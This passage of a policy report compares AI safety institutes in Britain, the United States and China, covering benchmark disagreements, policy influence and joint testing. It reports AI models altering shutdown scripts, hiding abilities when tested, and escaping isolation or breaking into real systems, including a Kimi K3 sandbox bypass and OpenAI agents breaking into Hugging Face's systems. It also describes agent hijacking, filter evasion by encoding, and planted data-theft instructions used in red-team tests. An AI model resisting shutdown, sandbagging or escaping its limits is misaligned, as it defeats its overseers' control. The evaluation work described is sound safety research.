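Sharing a benchmark would not solve the problem. Both organisations tested R1-0528 on the science questions of GPQA, apparently in the same "Diamond" version, but it scored 69.7 per cent in Shanghai and 81.3 per cent at CAISI. That gap is about twice the one CAISI found between R1-0528 and GPT-5. The Shanghai laboratory used the default settings of a Chinese testing platform and reused the platform's existing scores where it could, which may explain the gap. The two laboratories' results on hacking could differ even more, because the tools and time allowed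 matter much more there than on multiple-choice questions.

The newer tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 2026 | CAISI, May 2026 | UK AISI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 32 challenges in simulated networks | 285 hacking challenges | 70 short tasks and a 32-step network attack |
| Limit per attempt | 80 or 150 steps | 1 million weighted tokens | 2.5 million tokens, or 100 million for the network |
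| Strongest Anthropic model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| Form of the result | Score from 0 to 1 | Per cent solved, then months behind | Per cent solved or steps completed, then months behind |

Shanghai's most reassuring finding was that no model could carry an attack from one network into the next. By July, four closed models had completed the British network attack, which runs through four connected networks, and the best of them succeeded in seven of ten runs. Some of this change reflects real progress, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did not exist in February. But Shanghai had also stopped each attempt after 150 steps and had again left out Anthropic's strongest model, Opus 4.5, which had been available since November 2025. UK AISI regards Sonnet 4.5 as below the cyber frontier of its time.

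UK AISI developed a free testing program called Inspect, which CAISI uses for its agent tests and the Shanghai laboratory used in 2025, so software is not the main obstacle. But even close partners using the same program can get different scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment and 24 per cent in the joint assessment with Britain two weeks later. The difference is nearly three times the margin of error CAISI had stated for its score.

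Rankings are more reliable than scores. American models had the best overall results in the Shanghai laboratory's cyber test, as they did in the British and American tests. The Shanghai result is stronger evidence of their lead than CAISI's, because the laboratory exists to support Chinese industry and had nothing to gain from finding that Claude and GPT-5.2 were ahead. The order further down is less certain. The laboratory ranked Qwen3-max above Gemini 3 Pro, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI has published a cyber comparison of those two.

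## What influence each has had on rules and developers at home

Test results make the public safer only if a developer or an official acts on them. The clearest evidence of an institute's influence is that a developer changed a model or its release and credited the institute's findings. An official role in making a rule is also good evidence, such as when someone from the institute drafted it, chaired the committee behind it or briefed the leaders who approved it. A rule that merely repeats an institute's proposal is weaker evidence, though it counts for more if the proposal was unusual and the rule followed soon afterwards.

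Similar wording in two texts is weak evidence that one influenced the other, because both may draw on an older source or respond to the same event. Governments, companies and scientists all write about "red lines", "early warning" and "human control", and many did not get these terms from a safety institute. Real influence is just as easy to miss, especially in China, where leaders seldom explain whose advice they took.

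### Flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

The best evidence of the British and American institutes' influence comes from two developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025) reports that CAISI's engineers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws seemed harmless at first because other protections kept them from being exploited. But when the engineers combined them with a hijacking attack, they could take over the agent's session about half the time and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

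The British institute concentrated on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. Anthropic gave a similar account the same month in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Government testers had found a way to encode harmful conversations so that Anthropic's filters missed them, and the company redesigned its safeguards instead of only blocking that method.

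Both companies reported these cases themselves and had an interest in looking cooperative. Still, they named the testers, described specific repairs and admitted that outsiders had got past their defences, which is not especially flattering. Neither company described a release that the findings delayed or stopped. They document that the testing influenced how well a model's safeguards work, which is a smaller matter than whether the model is released.

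The institutes have less influence over Chinese developers, whose models they have mostly tested after release. In August 2026, a month after its release, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a British test environment, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

### CAISI and the bills in Congress

CAISI's effect on federal policy is harder to find. Politicians do use its findings. Commerce Secretary Lutnick treated the first DeepSeek report as proof of American dominance, and Senator Budd used the same work to argue for open publication, but each was supporting a position he probably already held. No public evidence links CAISI's tests to two of the government's most important decisions on frontier models, the executive order and the Fable 5 directive of June 2026.

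Some members of Congress want a federal evaluator with far more power than CAISI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals as they stood in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

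Under any of these, a bad test result could stop a release, which would narrow the gap between expertise and authority. The House Science Committee's draft would only give a center like CAISI a basis in law. None of the three major proposals has become law, and President Trump has argued that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported. The bills don't show that CAISI has persuaded Congress of anything, since their sponsors may be reacting to how little the center can do.

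### Britain's missing law

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, the institute still has no basis in legislation.

Ministers listen to Britain's institute. In 2025, Peter Kyle relied on a report it had co-published when he spoke to Parliament about loss of control of AI, and Jade Leung advises the prime minister. This shows trust and access, but not that the institute has changed any particular rule.

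Britain's institute therefore has well-documented influence on developers' safeguards but none on legislation. One likely reason is that fixing a flaw costs a company little and improves its product, whereas a law on frontier models would put Britain at odds with American companies and probably with their government.

### China's company pledges

CnAISDA's members have had their clearest influence on what Chinese companies promise. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They pledged to write safety frameworks with concrete risk thresholds at which they would have to take protective measures. Zhipu (Z.ai) was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. 01.AI and MiniMax joined around the Paris summit in February 2025.

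In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) released safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AI Frontiers found that they closely mirror the Seoul text. The similarity goes well beyond a shared phrase, and the Chinese version came seven months later, so the Seoul text was very probably the model.

CAICT, a CnAISDA member, helped bring this foreign safety idea to Chinese developers through the alliance, but that was two months before CnAISDA launched. CnAISDA itself contributed in July 2025, when companies, though not DeepSeek, repeated the commitments under its name at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation.

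The companies may have signed for reasons that had little to do with catastrophic risk. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) traced the AIIA's origin to a group of institutions led by four government bodies, among them MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration (CAC). Of its 567 named members in 2020, 511 were companies, but government bodies and state-owned enterprises held nearly half of the vice-chairs. The alliance also helps the state choose which companies to support. A company that won its medical AI competition in 2018 received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan from a state-backed fund. A start-up would hesitate to refuse a pledge from the alliance.

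The promises have had little visible effect. As of October 2025, according to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though companies elsewhere had also complied unevenly. The best sign of a change since then is Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Z.ai was the original Chinese signatory in Seoul, so the pledge may have influenced the delay, but neither CnAISDA nor any of its members is known to have asked for it.

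### The Politburo's study session

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, held a study session on AI. ChinaTalk describes these sessions as regular two-hour meetings on subjects the general secretary considers a priority. Singer and colleagues note that the April session was only the second on AI.

Xi Jinping's speech was mostly about growth. He called for self-reliance, a strong focus on applications and the use of the whole country's resources, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He also wanted development to be beneficial, safe and fair. The official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took the speech as a sign that the people around CnAISDA might be influencing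 the leadership.

The wording partly supports this, because CnAISDA had called in Paris for early warning of potentially catastrophic systems only two months before. But the party had promised a supervision system even earlier, at the Third Plenum, and monitoring, warning and emergency response are ordinary tools of government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of the country's top seven officials warned of unrestrained AI competition at the World Economic Forum in Davos, which was also before the association existed.

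The Politburo's choice of lecturer is some evidence against CnAISDA's influence on the session. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a CnAISDA member. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* describes Zheng as an expert in computer vision and pattern recognition, and says the choice suggests that the leaders' interest was broader than frontier models. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the session was struck by how closely its summary matched the party's earlier messages. The summary mentioned neither large language models nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches people at most intellectual work.

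At the Shanghai conference three months later, Zheng did warn that humans could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. If he told the Politburo the same in April, China's leaders heard the warning from someone outside CnAISDA. The association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, so by then it was at least helping to set the public agenda.

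### Framework 2.0 and its successor

The fullest official Chinese account of AI risk in 2025 was the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released on 15 September. It came from the standards committee TC260 and the computer emergency response centre (CNCERT), both under CAC. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies nearly thirty risks in the framework and several important changes from the first version, released in 2024.

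One was a system for grading risk by three factors: how intelligent the AI is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The drafters left each sector's regulators to adapt the grades. They also wrote that modern AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons to extremists, and proposed that developers keep sensitive material on such weapons out of training data. To guard against loss of control, they suggested circuit breakers and a "one-click" way to shut a system down in extreme situations. Their response to the misuse of open models was much weaker. They called for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others built on it, which would do little about criminals who deliberately retrain a model for harm.

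The first version, from September 2024, already covered loss of control, with a scenario in which future AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. It was published five months before CnAISDA's launch, so the association cannot have been the reason for including the scenario. Its members could still have contributed to version 2.0, which thanks many organisations, including research laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei.

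Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member, helped present the second version to the public. In a commentary on CAC's website, reported by China Daily, Wang called the shift from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control a "major leap". The regulator evidently trusted Wang to explain its thinking, but this doesn't show that Wang helped draft the text. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, which is not a member, also wrote an explanation and called the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

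TC260 quickly turns such voluntary documents into standards. It published a draft plan for standards four months after the first version, and ten days after the second it invited organisations to help write a formal standard on risk grading. The first rules still reflected the party's older concern with online content, and some of the planned standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025.

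In May 2026 CAC and other Chinese agencies went further on loss of control, issuing guidelines that require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and give users the final say over an agent's decisions. In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

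TC260 followed on 14 September with its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee cites industry reports of models that altered a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they recognised a test, or broke out of isolation and into real computer systems. It also writes that AI is beginning to speed up its own development, and that people should watch whether the pace and direction of progress escape human control.

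Some of this may owe more to foreign testers and foreign accidents than to CnAISDA. TC260 mentions tests in which advanced models completed multi-step simulated attacks on their own, a result UK AISI had reported two months earlier. In July, OpenAI agents had also escaped and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. But the committee's phrases on monitoring, risk warning and emergency response come almost word for word from the Politburo's summary. That similarity is good evidence of influence because standards committees are known to repeat the formulas that the party leadership settles on.

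Xinhua's announcement of the new framework, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's own centre for data and technology support among the drafters. Neither organisation belongs to CnAISDA.

| Step | Who led it | Known part of CnAISDA's people |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms, 2021 | Science ministry | Xue Lan chaired the advisory body |
| Company commitments, December 2024 | AIIA | CAICT has a leading role in the alliance |
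| Politburo session, April 2025 | Xi Jinping, with Zheng Nanning as lecturer | None known |
| Repeated commitments, July 2025 | CnAISDA | Companies signed under its name |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | TC260 and CNCERT, under CAC | Wang Yingchun explained it afterwards |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | CAC and other agencies | None known |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | TC260, under CAC | None named in the announcement |

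### Are the experts shaping policy?

Some observers think a small group of scientists has gradually persuaded the Chinese state to take catastrophic risk seriously. Others think the state uses these scientists to gain standing abroad while it puts economic growth first at home.

Of CnAISDA's experts, Xue Lan has the strongest link to the leadership's language. His advisory body's 2021 norms called for human control, and that call reappeared in Xi's Shanghai speech of July 2026 and in Framework 3.0. But the phrase is very general, and the party seeks to control most things anyway, so Xi hardly needed an adviser to suggest it.

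Much of the material is for readers in China, which is a stronger argument against seeing it as mere display. Sheehan and Singer point out that CAC released Framework 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China promoted the spread of AI through the world's economies. They conclude that the main audience was Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. In November 2026 an article in the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, also warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Matt Sheehan's view that this was the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

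This evidence makes it hard to argue that Beijing expresses concern only for foreign audiences, but it does not show that CnAISDA's experts produced that concern. In 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* doubted that academic debates had much influence on policymaking. It also expected a new world AI organisation to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That has not quite happened, since CnAISDA still meets foreign delegations. But TC260's principles for 2026 name the World AI Cooperation Organization as the platform for international cooperation.

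There is a strong case that growth comes first, because Chinese officials say so themselves. TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same paragraph of Framework 3.0 where it proposes work on catastrophic risks. The government's "AI+" plan aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. No Chinese safety document sets a target as precise.

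### Control and speed

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, offers a third explanation. Lee argues that Americans debate safety against speed, asking how fast models should advance when nobody can fully test or secure them. The main Chinese debate, Lee says, is about control against speed, with officials asking whether the rapid spread of AI will weaken the party's hold over information, data and social order.

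Lee's main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September. Chen listed political security first among six categories of AI risk, and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. He also wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter control of data, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology, none of which would slow development.

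Lee places the security ministry and CAC on the side of control, and MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission on the side of speed. People who worry about frontier risks, including those at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, have far less institutional authority than either side. Lee admits that this division is imperfect, since CAC also supervises the committee that writes the safety frameworks. That overlap is a bigger problem for the argument than Lee acknowledges. If the agency that polices political content also publishes warnings about runaway AI, people who worry about frontier risks may do best by presenting loss of control as another threat to order.

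The explanation works well for companies. A Chinese developer can lose its business if its chatbot says something politically sensitive, so it has good reason to address that risk before any distant catastrophe. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of interviews with specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics gives another reason. He says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can build on what American companies learn about alignment and security.

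Chinese leaders may also feel less urgency because they trust their own power to intervene. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. This might work for a system in a Chinese data centre, but not for a model that people around the world have already downloaded. TC260 itself acknowledges that nobody can repair every copy of an open model.

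Public opinion puts little pressure on the leadership to do more. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes this to political control rather than consent. American and British researchers can resign in protest or campaign for a law, but Yao and Xue depend mostly on private access and on officials tolerating their speeches.

### "Fearmongering"

After Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down, China's foreign ministry responded on 14 September 2026 that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called his proposal a "Cold War playbook". These reactions might suggest that growth matters more to Beijing than safety, but they are not conclusive.

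However, Amodei had asked for cooperation with China on the pace of development while also asking the United States to slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on advanced chips. Almost any Chinese government would have rejected both requests together, whatever it thought about the danger. Trump did not have that reason to object, but he denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China.

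TC260 released Framework 3.0, which includes a passage on AI that speeds up its own development, on the same day as the foreign ministry's statement. Chinese officials can believe that AI might escape control and still refuse to slow down, particularly when an American competitor asks them to.

The evidence best supports a modest version of each reading. The Chinese state has become more worried about loss of control since 2024, and CnAISDA's experts have probably supplied some of the ideas and much of the explanation. But no binding Chinese rule can yet be traced to the association, and ministries, targets and funding still favour growth. The legislation that Sun Xiaobo mentioned will be a better guide than any speech. If it requires tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control and gives the work to CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CnAISDA's members will have a power that neither UK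 AISI nor CAISI has.

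## The international network of institutes and China's place outside it

CnAISDA's main function is to represent China abroad, but it is not a member of the International Network, through which other countries' institutes work together. The network has had the same ten members since November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

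### From Seoul to San Francisco

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its founding document, the Seoul Statement, committed the signatories to very little. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that the statement set no specific goals. It listed only what cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research and exchanging evaluations.

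Signing did not guarantee membership. Germany and Italy had both signed, but neither was a member when Raimondo and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, announced in September that Kenya would be the final member for the time being. Countries could also join before setting up an institute, as Australia, France and Kenya did.

The members first met in San Francisco in November, with the United States as chair. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, they chose four priorities: safety research, best practices for testing, common ways of interpreting the results, and sharing information with countries at all stages of development. In their mission statement, published by ISED Canada as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the institutes described themselves as "technical organisations". They also agreed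 that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible.

The launch came with more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images of child abuse. The money consisted of separate commitments by the American, Australian and South Korean governments and several charitable funds, and none of it was a budget for the Network itself. The total seems to count only the first year of the annual commitments, since South Korea alone promised $7.2 million over four years.

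### Three joint tests

Between November 2024 and July 2025 the Network published three rounds of joint testing, all meant to improve methods rather than to decide whether a model was safe.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
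| Languages, February 2025 | Mainly Singapore, and Britain for cyber | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking |
| Agents, July 2025 | Mainly Singapore, and Britain, Australia and the EU for cyber | Four models, names withheld | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, hacking |

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that three teams gave the same model the same school mathematics problems and got different scores. Singapore's team reported 89.9 per cent, Britain's 94.8 and the American team 96.4. The teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found that their programs extracted the model's final answer differently and allowed it different amounts of text. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

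Scores on the reading test varied more, because the teams had instructed the model differently and not because of a mistake. Some questions could not be answered from the text, to test whether the model would make something up. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States, where the team had told it to reason step by step and had spent more time refining the instructions. Debugging cannot remove such a difference, because one laboratory may want to know what a model can do at its best and another how it performs with ordinary instructions, so each has to disclose its choice.

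### Testing safeguards in ten languages

For the next exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A third AI model rated the answers of the two models under test, and then people who knew the languages checked the ratings.

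*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other 73.7 per cent. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, except on privacy, where the models did worse in English. Jailbreaks were the main weakness. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably.

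The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9 per cent of the Japanese cases, 15 per cent of the Telugu and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin. The most common disagreement occurred when the model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge rated the answer acceptable because of the warning. Two laboratories could therefore use identical prompts and still reach different conclusions about a model's safety because they used different judges.

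The Network carried out its Chinese-language testing without a Chinese institute. Australia reran the Mandarin test, and Canada's institute led the Cantonese testing. The Canadian reviewers judged answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some of the prompts no longer made sense. One prompt was meant to test respect for copyright but used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada. A mainland institute could have supplied more native speakers, but it might have judged some answers by Chinese law, under which a frank reply about politics can count as unsafe.

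Britain ran the cyber tests, with analysis from the United States and translations from Japan and South Korea. This time the members agreed on the instructions to the model before they started. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with saving much of the time that the pilot teams had spent reconciling their results.

### Testing agents

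The Network published the agent tests to accompany its meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The list of participants includes every member except the United States, although the cyber tests used CAISI's version of one benchmark.

Singapore led the work on fraud and data leaks. Two agents each received 156 tasks per language and simulated tools, such as a program for sending email. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but the agent would encounter a hidden instruction to steal data or money along the way. A third group was harmless but vague, so a careless agent might send private information to the wrong person. To pass, an agent had to refuse the malicious tasks and complete the harmless ones safely, or ask for clarification.

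*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for one agent and 23 per cent for the other. These figures reflect skill as well as safety, since agents often failed harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. In Farsi, however, Canada's team found that agents sometimes looked safer than they were because they could not operate the translated tools and so left harmful tasks unfinished. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

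In the cyber part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks, usually with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Raising the amount of text a model could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. More randomness in the output made one model worse. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E in their statistical analysis but as Model F in their list of findings, and the detailed results support Model E.

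Faults in the test environment were more worrying. On one of the two benchmarks, a keyword search found signs of faults, such as missing files, in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. The models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the faults may have lowered their scores.

### Getting the same result in different laboratories

The pilot offers a way to investigate why Shanghai's and CAISI's scores for DeepSeek R1-0528 on science questions differ by almost 12 points. The pilot teams began with a gap a little more than half as large and traced it to their software within weeks. They could do so because they met every week and shared their code and logs. No public agreement between Shanghai and CAISI provides for such meetings or sharing.

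Similar cooperation on agents would take more work. Laboratories would need identical test environments, a check that every task is solvable, and human reviewers who agree on what counts as harmful. The Network's results also come from models well below today's frontier. Instructions and token limits hardly affected those models, but they might matter much more for one that can carry out a long attack. Seah and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for token limits.

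Some members have continued to work together in smaller groups. The page for Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026) describes a joint test with South Korea of how agents handled 12 office and customer service tasks. Agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle private data.

### A new name and a British coordinator

In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the Network's new name to its priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate it.

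The United States remained influential. CAISI hosted the December meeting in San Diego, and NIST (2026) later said that the consensus there reflected many of the center's efforts. NIST also promised that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

The Network's members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first guide to best practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide builds on NIST guidance and explains to outside evaluators how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, bring out a model's full ability and record what happened. Canada's institute argued separately for publishing as much as possible about evaluations, except details that could help an attacker. The French institute advised evaluators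 with little money to start from the decision a test is meant to inform. The Network plans to focus on agents next.

This agenda is narrower than the one the Network began with, which makes Chinese participation easier in principle, because countries can agree on how to score a hacking test without agreeing on how to regulate AI. The guide is also public, so the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT could follow it without joining the Network.

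### Was China refused?

China took part in the Seoul summit but did not join the Seoul Statement. DigiChina found in February 2025 that the reasons for China's absence from the Network were unclear, and recorded three explanations that observers were discussing privately. China may have been too slow to create an institute, the organisers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

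The Network's announcements in 2024, 2025 and 2026 list its members without mentioning a Chinese application, an invitation or a refusal. They therefore do not establish that the Network rejected China or that China chose to stay out.

China's initial lack of an institute does not fully explain its absence from the Network, because Australia, France and Kenya joined without one. China has also had an institute, CnAISDA, since February 2025, and the membership has not changed since then. The Network may have stopped growing for reasons that have little to do with China, since India announced an institute in January 2025 and is not a member either.

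China probably received no invitation to the Network in 2024 because the organisers preferred like-minded partners. The Network was an American initiative, Raimondo and Blinken announced its final member, and CSIS recommended it as a way to extend American leadership in AI governance. But this evidence would also fit if Beijing had never shown any interest.

Although China was excluded from the Network, the organisers of the San Francisco meeting invited scientists from non-member governments, and individual Chinese experts joined some sessions.

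### The case for and against a Chinese seat

The main argument for admitting China is that the Network's members already spend much of their time on Chinese models, and Chinese evaluators test American ones. Joint exercises on public benchmarks and open models could show how comparable their scores are. These exercises would carry little risk because the Network already publishes most of what it learns from them. China's institutions could also help with the languages that Canada and Australia have had to cover.

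Opponents of Chinese participation can reply that the Network's work will not stay so harmless. The Network is turning to agents, and discussing how to get the best hacking performance out of a model helps attackers as well as testers. CAISI would also be working with a country whose AI systems it has been instructed to assess as an adversary's. DigiChina expected opposition to persist, particularly after the success of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models heightened the sense of competition.

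It is also unclear who would represent China. CnAISDA has no testers of its own, and the members that do are awkward choices because they either develop models themselves or, like CAICT, belong to an industry ministry. The representative should therefore be chosen carefully, but this is a weak reason to exclude China, since the Network accepted Kenya before Kenya had an institute, and Canada and France also divide the work among several organisations.

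The Americans' likely reaction is a more serious obstacle. The United States was not listed as a participant in the agent tests, even though China was not involved. If admitting China led the United States to withdraw altogether, the Network would lose the institute with the most agreements to test unreleased American models, and joint work on Chinese models would also become harder.

Observer status would avoid some of these problems. A Chinese observer could attend open sessions, run the public benchmarks with the Network's settings and compare logs, while the members kept confidential discussions to themselves. The San Francisco meeting is a partial precedent. Beijing might dislike having a lower status than Kenya or Singapore, and some American officials would oppose even observer status. But it would be worth trying if China sent engineers from Shanghai or CAICT. If China sent only the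 well-known professors, the Network would learn little it could not hear at a conference.

### Contacts without membership

Singapore, a member of the Network, has already included BAAI, a CnAISDA institution, in testing. In November and December 2024 its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), organised a red-teaming challenge, in which people try to make models misbehave. More than 350 participants from nine countries looked for biased stereotypes in four language models, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). IMDA lists BAAI as the Chinese partner, responsible for testing in English and Chinese. Singapore's institute said such projects supported the Network's testing, so a Chinese body contributed indirectly to the Network before CnAISDA existed.

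The earlier challenge was about cultural bias, a much less sensitive subject than cyberattacks. The 2026 challenge looked at apps that leak data, and IMDA (2026) names Concordia AI, which is not state-backed, as the Chinese partner in place of the state-backed BAAI. The United States had put BAAI on its trade blacklist in the meantime, but IMDA gives no reason for the change.

Britain has approached Chinese bodies through invitations and meetings, from the Bletchley summit to CnAISDA's gathering in Shanghai in July 2026. As far as is publicly known, these meetings and invitations have not led to a working relationship between British testers and Chinese engineers. A technical contact at Moonshot might have solved the hosting problem that limited the British and American tests of Kimi K3.

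Chinese scientists also contributed to the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. Governments and international organisations nominated the members of its advisory panel, on which Zeng Yi represented China, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin were among the senior advisers. The report reviews published research, so its contributors did not have to exchange models or confidential results. It shows that Chinese and Western experts can work together to describe the risks. But Zeng, Yao and Zhang were already the Chinese scientists whom foreigners met most often, and the report did little to involve the people who run China's tests.

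### The World AI Cooperation Organization

While outside the Network, China was building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang presented the plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2025 and warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony.

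The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*), as well as Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Fudan University (2026) reported that seven more countries signed on 31 July: Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. None of these countries belongs to the International Network.

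WAICO's purpose is much broader than testing. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes an independent body of governments, guided by the UN Charter, that will promote cooperation and global governance and help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". China's foreign ministry has emphasised closing the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not. Outlook Business listed training, research partnerships and the sharing of open-source models among its offerings.

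These accounts mention no role for WAICO in testing models. It could take one on, since CnAISDA's Paris document proposed shared platforms for safety testing in developing countries, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory is in the same city as WAICO's new headquarters. A government in Togo or Laos that wants to use a Chinese open model might well want help checking it. But if WAICO offered only Chinese tests of Chinese models, its members would have reason to seek independent tests as well.

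### Will WAICO replace CnAISDA?

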